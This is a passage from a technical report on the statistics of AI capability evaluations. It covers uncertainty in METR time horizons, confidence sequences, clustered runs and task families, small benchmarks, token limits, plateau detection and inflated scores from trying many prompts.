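For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main authors says that, as far as they know, the true horizon could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A developer with a four-hour threshold therefore couldn't declare that the model had reached it or that the model was below it.

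Horizons vary by multiples, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. If the errors are roughly normal on that scale, the lower end of the interval implies a standard error $s$ of about 0.50. To declare the threshold reached with a one-sided error rate of 5%, the developer needs

$$\hat h\,e^{-1.645\,s} \ge 4 \text{ hours}.$$

With $s$ at 0.50, the estimate $\hat h$ has to be at least nine hours to clear the threshold. An estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes would clear it if the developer reduced $s$ to 0.11 or less, which would take about 19 times as many task families. If the true horizon were 4 hours 49 minutes, a study of that size would succeed only about half the time, because the estimate would fall below the true value the other half. Succeeding 80% of the time would take about 44 times the original number of families.

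Comparing two models is easier because both attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers both horizons. However, METR bootstraps each model separately, so a reader can't work out the uncertainty of the difference from the two published intervals. Estimating it requires using the same resampled tasks for both models.

### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap allows for the choice of tasks but takes the rest of the analysis as given. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made the curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR reports that correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size would take an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes to 3 hours 51 minutes, below a four-hour threshold. The bootstrap couldn't have revealed the problem, because every refit used the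 same penalty.

METR also reanalysed Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human task times | 5 h 20 min |

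Every estimate is above four hours, but METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and half of 7 hours 11 minutes is less than four hours. An evaluator could declare the threshold reached if they had chosen the standard fit, but not if they had chosen private tasks. METR considers the adjustment for task times very uncertain, so the table doesn't show which estimate is right.

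In the second row, oddly, a model with better results gets a shorter horizon. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the crossing to a shorter length. A model could therefore improve and drop back below a threshold it had passed.

This happens because the suite has too few long tasks to estimate the far end of the curve precisely. None takes a human more than 30 hours. In a public discussion of METR's data, a statistician who works with METR estimated that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the other times are estimates. METR (2026) notes that even its expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do.

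METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its results can still provide good evidence that its horizon is above four hours, but no evidence that it is below 40 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

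*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that shift all the models' horizons together leave the growth rate almost unchanged, but they can easily change whether one model's horizon is above four hours.

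*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor choice, because a tiny gain in ability could move a model past it.

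### Which growth curve?

A forecast of when models will reach a threshold also depends on the shape of the trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis published on LessWrong, fitted four shapes to METR's data: exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ:

| Growth curve | Horizon reaches one month of work | Horizon reaches 125 years of work |
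|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average forecasts. The 95% interval for the 125-year threshold runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the exponential curve and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic curve, so the two overlap by less than a year. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the shape of its curve.

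METR's side replied that the data go back to 2019 and predicted that some of the shapes would fit the early years badly. After the older models were added to the reanalysis, the four shapes still fitted almost equally well, though none matched a visible bend in the early data. METR defends the exponential trend because it fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. But this doesn't rule out the quadratic and power-law curves, which depart from exponential growth more gently.

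The two sides differed more over the 80% horizon. For a model that appears to be Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis estimated about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. The METR statistician's model gave recent leading systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's figures. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. If the threshold were 30 minutes, whether it was declared crossed would depend on which analysis was used.

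### Looking again at every release

Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview's jump was unusual by refitting the index at each earlier release date with only the data available then. This shows whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

Suppose evaluators declared an acceleration whenever a new model was above the one-sided 95% prediction limit from its predecessors. If the trend never changed and the scatter around it was independent and normal, the comparisons would be independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be 23% over five releases and 40% over ten.

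Evaluators can prevent this by dividing the error rate among future releases. They could allow 2.5% for the first release, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The threshold then rises with every release. If they knew the amount of scatter, the first model would have to be 1.96 standard errors above the trend to count as an acceleration, and the fifth almost three.

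Evaluators can also take repeated looks at a single quantity by re-estimating it as data arrive. They might check a model's score after each batch of tasks and stop once the lower limit clears the threshold. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that, with this kind of repeated testing, an ordinary two-sided 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 14% after five equally spaced looks and about 19% after ten. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

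A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value $\theta$ with a stated probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\alpha$$

A simultaneous band gives this kind of guarantee across budgets. A confidence sequence gives it across sample sizes, so evaluators can check the results as often as they like and stop sampling for any reason.

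One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the score. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets on the results at odds that would be fair if that value were true. At fair odds, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. After each result, the confidence set contains the values whose gamblers have never reached $20, so the chance that it ever excludes the true value is at most 5%. The sequential test for the absence of a capability, which stops when a likelihood ratio reaches 20, works the same way.

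For independent task scores between 0 and 1, a version that goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins extends on either side of the average by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2(1+nr)}{n^2 r}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{1+nr}}{\alpha}}.$$

The evaluators choose the constant $r$ in advance to suit the sample size they care about most. With $r = 0.08$, the sequence is most efficient at around 100 tasks. The table compares the sequence with an ordinary interval for a score near 50%.

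| Tasks completed | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19.6 points | ±32.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±15.2 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±7.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.1 points |

At 100 tasks, the confidence sequence is about 55% wider than an ordinary interval, and it needs about 250 tasks to match the ordinary interval's precision at 100. Evaluators who can limit themselves to a few looks at the data can use a narrower interval. A method that Stuart Pocock published for clinical trials in 1977 allows five equally spaced looks with a multiplier of 2.41 on the standard error, compared with about 3.04 for the confidence sequence at its most efficient.

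A confidence sequence requires the estimated quantity to stay the same, which is hard to ensure for a trend across releases. METR has replaced its first task suite with a larger one, and Anthropic's index can shift whenever the company adds benchmarks and refits it. After such a change, evaluators need to rescore the older models on the new scale and start a new sequence with its own share of the error rate.

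## Sampling features of benchmark data that break the guarantees

The error rates in the preceding sections hold only if the data arose as each method assumes. Most of the worked examples had 100 tasks, drawn independently from a large pool and attempted once each. Real benchmarks often have fewer tasks, several runs of each, and groups of similar tasks.

### Runs are not tasks

When a model makes five runs on each of 100 tasks, the results file has 500 rows. A bootstrap that resamples those rows as if they came from 500 different tasks makes the band too narrow, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again.

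Let $n$ be the number of tasks and $r$ the number of runs per task. At budget $b$, let $\sigma_B^2(b)$ be the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate, and $\sigma_W^2(b)$ the average variance between runs on the same task. The variance of the observed score is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\theta(b)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2(b) + \frac{\sigma_W^2(b)}{r}\right).$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term. An analyst who counts every run as a task divides both terms by $r$, which understates the variance by a factor of

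$$1 + (r-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, it is about three-quarters at 64 answers per question. With that share and five runs per task, the factor is 4, so a correct interval is twice as wide as the naive one. The naive 95% interval contains the true score about 67% of the time, and the naive one-sided 5% test has an error rate of about 21%.

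Dependence between runs of the same task is easy to spot. If all 500 runs, five per task, were independent with a 50% success rate, only about 6% of tasks would have five identical results. On many benchmarks, most tasks have either all successes or all failures.

Evaluators fix this by treating the task as the unit, as the sup-t band does. They compute the standard error from the $n$ task averages, and when bootstrapping, they resample whole tasks, keeping each task's runs and budgets together.

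### A fixed list or a population of questions

Whether the error should include the variance between tasks depends on the claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

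For benchmark accuracy, the only chance error comes from the model's inconsistency between runs. The table shows 95% margins for a score of 50% when three-quarters of the variance is between tasks.

| Design | Total runs | Margin for the fixed list | Margin for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | ±4.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | ±2.2 points | ±8.8 points |
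| 100 tasks, 50 runs each | 5,000 | ±0.7 points | ±8.5 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | ±2.2 points | ±4.4 points |

A score of 55% from 100 tasks with five runs each would therefore establish that the model exceeds 50% on those 100 tasks, but not on tasks of that kind in general. A safety policy normally depends on the second claim, because an attacker won't be restricted to the benchmark's questions.

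NIST notes that the usual standard error, computed from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population of questions. Kotawala (2026) goes further in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, saying that a gap on only the listed items is a fixed quantity that needs no hypothesis test. That is true only if each model gives the same answers on every run. Otherwise the variance between runs remains, and evaluators need at least two runs per task to measure it.

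The table also shows that adding tasks narrows the population margin more than adding runs does. Spreading 500 runs over 500 tasks halves the margin that 100 tasks give, while doing ten times as many runs on the same 100 tasks barely changes it. Yang gained more power from extra problems than from extra attempts for the same reason. But evaluators can't always cut the number of runs per task, because the standard estimate of pass@k needs at least $k$ attempts at each problem.

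A statistical model can reduce the number of attempts needed per task by extrapolating. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a flexible distribution to the success rates of all the tasks and estimates results for 60 attempts from only five. With 30 competition mathematics problems, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide because they allow for the limited number of tasks. The intervals for all 20 models and all three metrics contained the value from 80 attempts per task. This is weaker support than it seems, because the 80 attempts were at the same 30 problems, and an interval wide enough for a new set of problems should nearly always contain a value computed from the old set.

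Comparing two models on the same tasks removes much of the variance between tasks. In 40 comparisons of small open models, Kotawala found that an analysis treating the two sets of results as independent needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired analysis.

Evaluators sample scaffolds as well as tasks. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions, and the two together make up an AI agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks with two or three scaffolds each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty came mainly from having so few scaffolds. A band computed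 over tasks therefore supports a claim only about the model in the scaffold the evaluators used.

### Families of related tasks

Two tasks that involve the same kind of software flaw provide less information than two unrelated tasks. If a benchmark contains families of such related tasks, the task averages are correlated within each family, so a bootstrap that resamples individual tasks again makes the band too narrow. The factor for repeated runs also applies here, with the average family size in place of $r$ and the correlation within families in place of $\rho$.

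Even a tiny correlation within families of questions matters when the families are large. Kotawala examined the ten leading models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the variance was 31.5 times as large as for independent questions. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one between these two models rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark contains. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking when questions were treated as independent, and six when the correlation was taken into account.

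That result depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half gave five pairs instead of six, and grouping by difficulty gave all nine. Random groups, which should make no difference, returned the count to four. Evaluators should therefore define the groups by how the tasks were written, before seeing any results.

They also need to decide whether the families are a sample. If a claim covers further questions from the same 14 subjects, in the same proportions, differences between subjects add no error. The correction is necessary when the claim extends to other subjects. Similarly, *Best Practice* (2026), official guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes the number of test items, which affects statistical power, from their diversity, which supports broader conclusions.

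A sup-t band can be repaired by drawing one random number per family instead of one per task. The sample size is then the number of families, and 14 is too few for a method that is accurate only in large samples.

### Twelve tasks, or one

The FrontierMath curves of McFadyen and colleagues are based on 12 tasks. If a model attempts each task once, it has to solve at least ten to show that its true score is 50% or more with a one-sided error rate of 5%. Running each task five times hardly helps if the model nearly always gets the same result on every run of a given task.

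AISI's simulated network attacks, which it calls cyber ranges, are an extreme case. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses only two, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results for The Last Ones:

| Model | Complete solutions | Exact 95% interval |
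|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

These binomial intervals are valid for any number of attempts, and both include 50%. To show that a model solves this range at least half the time, evaluators would need nine successes in ten attempts. The data also don't establish that the first model is better than the second. Randomly shuffling the 20 results between the two models would give the first a lead of at least three successes about 18% of the time.

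These intervals also apply to only one simulated network. Ten attempts at one task provide no information about how much success rates vary between tasks, and adding a second task helps little. Mythos Preview solved the other range in three of ten attempts, so its average across the two is 45%. With two tasks, the usual 95% interval for a population average extends 12.7 standard errors on either side, which is 191 percentage points here.

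In The Last Ones, later steps build on earlier ones, so a run that stalls at step 9 of 32 usually fails every step after it. The steps give a finer measure of each run, but counting them as 32 separate tasks would overstate the number of independent results.

AISI plots the average number of steps against tokens used and shades the range from the worst run to the best. With ten runs, an eleventh would fall inside the shading at least 82% of the time at any one token budget. The shading shows the spread of single runs, so it tends to widen as evaluators add runs, whereas an interval for the average would narrow.

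*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes evalstats, a software package released in 2026 that uses simulation results to choose methods for small evaluations. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude FrontierMath's 12 tasks and the cyber ranges. This cut-off is partly a matter of judgement, because an exact interval is still correct with fewer items but is often too wide to support a conclusion.

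### Scores near 0% and 100%

A sup-t band shrinks to a single point when a model solves no tasks and is unreliable when the model solves only one or two.

Suppose the threshold is 5%. A model with a true score of exactly 5% will succeed on two or fewer of 100 tasks in about 12% of studies. With two successes, the estimate is 2%, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the usual 95% interval ends at 4.7%. The evaluators would therefore wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold in about 12% of studies instead of the intended 2.5%, because a score that is low by chance also has a smaller standard error. A multiplier bootstrap uses the same standard errors, so it can't correct them.

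The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true score instead of from the observed score. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks and a multiplier $z$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With two successes in 100 tasks and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. If the true score is 5%, the interval's upper end falls below 5% in only 0.6% of studies of 100 tasks.

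*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports simulations that included pass rates from 2% to 98%. The Wilson interval contained the true value at least 90.8% of the time in every setting, while coverage for both the usual interval and the ordinary bootstrap fell as low as 16.6%. A model that solves 2% of a large pool will solve none of ten tasks about 82% of the time, and every bootstrap resample then consists entirely of failures. The difference was smaller on samples from real benchmark results. With 15 items, the bootstrap interval contained the true value 85.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%. With 100 items, the two were almost equal.

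To cover several budgets at once with fewer than 100 items, the package's recommended correction is Šidák's. It gives each of $m$ intervals a confidence level of

$$0.95^{1/m},$$

which is about 99.5% for ten budgets and raises $z$ from 1.96 to 2.80. If a model then solves none of 100 tasks at the smallest budget, the interval there runs from 0% to 7.3% instead of shrinking to a point.

In the simulations, Šidák-adjusted intervals contained all the true values at least 89.7% of the time in every setting. A bootstrap version of the sup-t method performed poorly on small sets of coarse scores and became the better choice only at around 200 items. However, these simulations compared pairs of models, not budgets along a curve, where errors at neighbouring budgets are often more strongly correlated. A Šidák band covering many budgets may therefore be much wider than necessary. With a small benchmark,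 it makes sense to choose a few budgets in advance.

Scores near 100% cause the same problem. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, but only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those tasks are a random sample of long tasks, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. Establishing a rate of at least 80% would take 14 tasks without a failure. No bootstrap resample of six successes contains a failure, so resampling can't represent the uncertainty about how often the model would fail on other long tasks.

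A simple check is to count the successes and failures at every budget. For comparisons between models, evalstats stops recommending its preferred resampling test if either outcome occurs fewer than five times in any group.

### Tied scores in an envelope test

A global envelope test has an exact error rate only when there are no ties, but benchmark scores often tie. With 12 tasks and one run each, a score can take only 13 values.

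In a test at a single budget with a threshold of 50%, evaluators might simulate 19 scores from a model with a true score of exactly 50% and reject the null hypothesis if the observed score is the highest of the 20. Without ties, the error rate would be 5%. With 12 tasks, it is 8.7% if they count a tie for first place as highest, and 2.9% if they don't.

A different problem arises at budgets too small for either of two models to solve anything. The observed difference between them and every shuffled difference are then zero. If the software gives tied curves the lowest rank available, they all get rank 1 at that budget. Every curve then has an extreme rank of 1, and the test can never reject, even if one model is far ahead at larger budgets.

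Giving tied curves the average of the ranks they share solves this problem, because a budget where all the curves tie then makes none of them look extreme. If some curves still tie in the final ordering, using the upper end of the p-value interval keeps the error rate at or below the stated level but reduces power. Breaking the ties at random would give an error rate of exactly 5%, but two teams with the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

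### Models that differ in more than their averages

Two models can have the same average score without being exchangeable, and a test that shuffles runs between them can then reject for a reason unrelated to the average.

Suppose two models both score 50% on a large pool of tasks. Model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B solves every task half the time. The evaluators draw tasks from the pool, run each model five times per task and shuffle the ten runs within each task. A one-sided 5% test of average scores would wrongly favor A in about 20% of studies, because the shuffle reproduces the variation between runs but not the variation in how many of the drawn tasks A can solve.

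Evaluators can detect this by comparing how many tasks each model solves zero, one, two, three, four and five times. They can fix it by swapping the models' complete sets of runs on a task, using one coin toss per task. Each shuffled curve then includes the variation between tasks, and the error rate in this example returns to 5%. The test is exact if the differences between the models are symmetric around zero across tasks. If one model is slightly worse on most tasks and much better on a few, evaluators can divide the difference at each budget by its standard error, recomputed after every shuffle. The error rate is then approximately correct when there are many tasks.

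A difference in spread is more harmful when the models have unequal numbers of runs. Suppose that, on a single cyber range, the new model has five runs and the reference model has 20, and the new model's scores have three times the standard deviation. Shuffling all 25 runs spreads the new model's variability over both groups, so the test underestimates how much the average of the five runs varies. A nominal 5% test would wrongly reject about 16% of the time. Equal numbers of runs would remove most of this problem.

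### Mixed models

NIST proposes generalized linear mixed models as a way of handling several sources of variation together. A simple version for one benchmark gives the probability $p$ that model $m$ solves task $i$ as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_m + v_i + w_{im}.$$

The term $u_m$ is the model's general ability, $v_i$ is how easy the task is, and $w_{im}$ allows for tasks that suit one model better than another. Hardy and colleagues use a larger version with terms for scaffolds. They model success and failure directly because normal approximations to the scores are particularly misleading near 0% and 100%.

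On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy from mixed models than from simple averages. The intervals are narrower because mixed models make extra assumptions. The version from Hardy and colleagues assumes that each kind of term follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, independently of the others. A benchmark of very easy and nearly impossible tasks, with little in between, doesn't fit these assumptions. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and stresses that evaluators should disclose those assumptions.

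A mixed model fitted separately at each budget still gives pointwise intervals, so finding the first crossing from them requires a simultaneous correction. Mixed models also can't make up for missing data. With only one or two cyber ranges, a Bayesian estimate of the variation between ranges comes almost entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

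## Measurement problems that no band covers

A confidence band accounts for the chance error in a measured curve. If the curve misstates the capability that the threshold refers to, running more tasks only narrows the band around the wrong value. Errors that lower the curve lead to missed crossings, and errors that raise it lead to false ones.

### Token and time limits

Evaluators usually count a run that hits its limit as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with a slightly higher limit. For a single model this can only lower the score, so it leads to missed crossings. When evaluators compare two models, the error can favor either model, because the limit may cut off one far more often than the other.

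Yang measured the effect by comparing DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the reinforcement-trained models described earlier, with its base model. Both attempted the same 1,000 mathematics problems under three limits on answer length. The crossing here is the point where the trained model falls behind the base model.

| Tokens per answer | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Trained model's lead at 1 attempt | Does it fall behind with more attempts? |
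|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible at 27 attempts, but the band doesn't support it |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Supported, between 9 and 33 attempts |

Each band is valid for the curve at its own answer-length limit. But more than half of the trained model's 19-point lead disappeared once the limit was high enough for the base model to finish its answers.

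The tightest limit hid a crossing in this case, but on 542 programming problems a tight limit made the trained models look worse. With 8,000 tokens per answer, DeepScaleR and a second trained model, ProRL, were ahead of their base model at one attempt and had no supported loss with more attempts. With 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the base model's answers and 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers, and both trained models were significantly behind at every number of attempts up to 64.

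Evaluators can count the cut-off runs as successes to see how much the limit could have lowered the score. If a model succeeds in 42% of its runs and the limit cuts off another 12%, the same runs without a limit would have given a score between 42% and 54%. The evaluators then can't claim that the model would stay below 50% without the limit, however narrow their band is.

A fixed token limit can greatly reduce measured capability on long tasks. Across 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. An evaluator using the lower limit would have missed the crossing of an eight-hour threshold.

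The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If horizons doubled every five months at the lower limit, they would double about every three months at the higher one, so a forecast based on the lower limit would put the crossing too late.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. In AISI's data, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If the model followed that pattern, it would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens, and evaluators who stopped at 10 million would measure 17.5%. The average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times.

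Time limits have the same effect as token limits. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for analog circuit layout, GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write new tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. When one agent had 180 minutes instead of 45, its scores rose unevenly and the order of the three task suites changed.

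A low token limit is sometimes appropriate. If a policy concerns what people can do with 2.5 million tokens, the score at that limit is the right one to test.

### Calling a plateau

A claim that a model has not reached a threshold covers only the budgets tested. If the curve looks flat at the end, evaluators may be tempted to extend the claim to larger budgets, but they may miss a crossing if the curve is still rising.

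McFadyen and colleagues measure growth at the token cap by comparing the score there with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the observed score in percentage points, and dividing by $\log_{10} 2$ converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase a plateau. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench by 16,000.

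McFadyen and colleagues present the rule as a description and give no error rate for it. With 100 tasks and five trajectories per task, the result depends on very few runs. One success between half the cap and the cap gives a growth rate of 0.7 points per tenfold increase, and two give 1.3, so the rule calls a plateau if at most one of the 500 trajectories succeeds in that range. If the true growth rate were 2 points and the trajectories were independent, the rule would still call a plateau about 20% of the time. FrontierMath has only 60 trajectories per model and condition, so a single success in that range gives a growth rate of 5.5 points. A model with a true growth rate of 5 points would have no successes there about 40% of the time, and would then appear to have levelled off.

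An evaluation's stopping rule can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues ended a trajectory when another model judged that three or more submissions in a row had the same meaning. Without feedback, this rule ended 94% of the FrontierMath trajectories, and the other 6% used up their tokens. A curve can't keep rising once most of the runs have stopped, so the flat stretch is weak evidence of what the model could do with a different prompt or a rule that kept it working.

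Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, use a statistical test instead. They run each task afresh at several budgets and compute a lower confidence bound $C_k$ for the average gain from budget $k$ to budget $k+1$. The plateau is at budget

$$k^* = \max\{k : C_k > 0\} + 1,$$

which is the end of the last step with a significant gain. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of steps.

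In their worked example, the open model Qwen3-235B attempted 189 search tasks once at each of five budgets from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The first three budget increases produced significant gains and the last did not, so they placed the plateau at 112,000 tokens.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of certifying a gain that isn't there, which would put the plateau too late. But it raises the chance of overlooking a real gain and putting the plateau too early, which is the error that leads to a missed crossing.

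Suppose the results on 20% of the 189 tasks change from one budget to the next. The standard error of the gain is then about 3.1 points, and with four steps an observed gain must reach 6.9 points to be significant. The test would miss a true gain of 3 points about 90% of the time. Four such gains add up to 12 points, which a single comparison of the smallest and largest budgets would probably detect. Li and colleagues suggest that spacing the budgets more closely locates the plateau more precisely, but it also makes each gain smaller and harder to detect.

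To show a plateau, evaluators must rule out growth above a chosen margin, as with any claim of no difference. This takes more data than either rule suggests. If none of 500 independent trajectories succeeds between half the cap and the cap, the upper 95% bound on growth is still 2 percentage points per tenfold increase. Bringing the bound below 1 point takes 994 trajectories with no successes in that range.

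Even that would establish a plateau only up to the cap. On AISI's The Last Ones, a curve of complete solutions would have been flat at zero up to 30 million tokens.

### Feedback, resubmission and parallel runs

A score also depends on how many answers a model may submit, whether it learns which ones are right, and how it divides its tokens among separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues measured all three effects on the same six models. The first two columns of the table show how many points the average success rate rose when the models could submit more than once. The last two compare one run that uses the whole token budget with ten runs that share it and count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

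| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, with feedback | One run | Ten runs, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Feedback significantly improved eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score is below a 50% threshold with one run and above it with ten, even though the models and total tokens are the same.

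The relevant score depends on the situation the threshold is meant to cover. Someone attacking a computer network soon finds out whether the attack worked and can try again. A test that allows only one submission and gives no feedback would understate what that attacker could do and lead to a missed crossing. Someone asking a medical question usually can't tell which of ten answers is right, so a test that gives credit for any correct answer could produce a false crossing.

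Li and colleagues measured how much this second problem matters. Going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct run by roughly half. But when the models had to pick one of their own runs as the final answer, they often picked a wrong one, and their accuracy sometimes fell as the number of runs grew.

A model's score also depends on which tools it is given. Li and colleagues tested ten models first with only the tools made for each kind of task, then with one large set for all tasks. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9% to 47.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7% of its average score and did better on web searches, partly because it found useful tools intended for other tasks.

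### Reporting the best of several attempts at elicitation

Evaluators often try several prompts or scaffolds and report the highest score. That score is too high on average, because the prompt or scaffold that produced it probably came out on top partly by chance.

Suppose evaluators try $m$ prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true score is 45% with every one of them. Each observed score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are roughly normal and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the highest score exceeds the true one by an average of

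$$a_m \cdot \mathrm{se} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $a_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ independent standard normal variables.

| Prompts tried | $a_m$ | Average excess, fresh tasks for each prompt | Average excess, shared tasks with $\rho = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |

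Suppose a model's true success rate is 45% with each of five prompts, and evaluators test each prompt on a fresh set of 100 tasks. The best of the five scores averages 50.8%, which is above a 50% threshold. An ordinary band around the winning curve would be centred on that inflated score. If the evaluators rerun the winning prompt on 100 new tasks, the expected score returns to 45%, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

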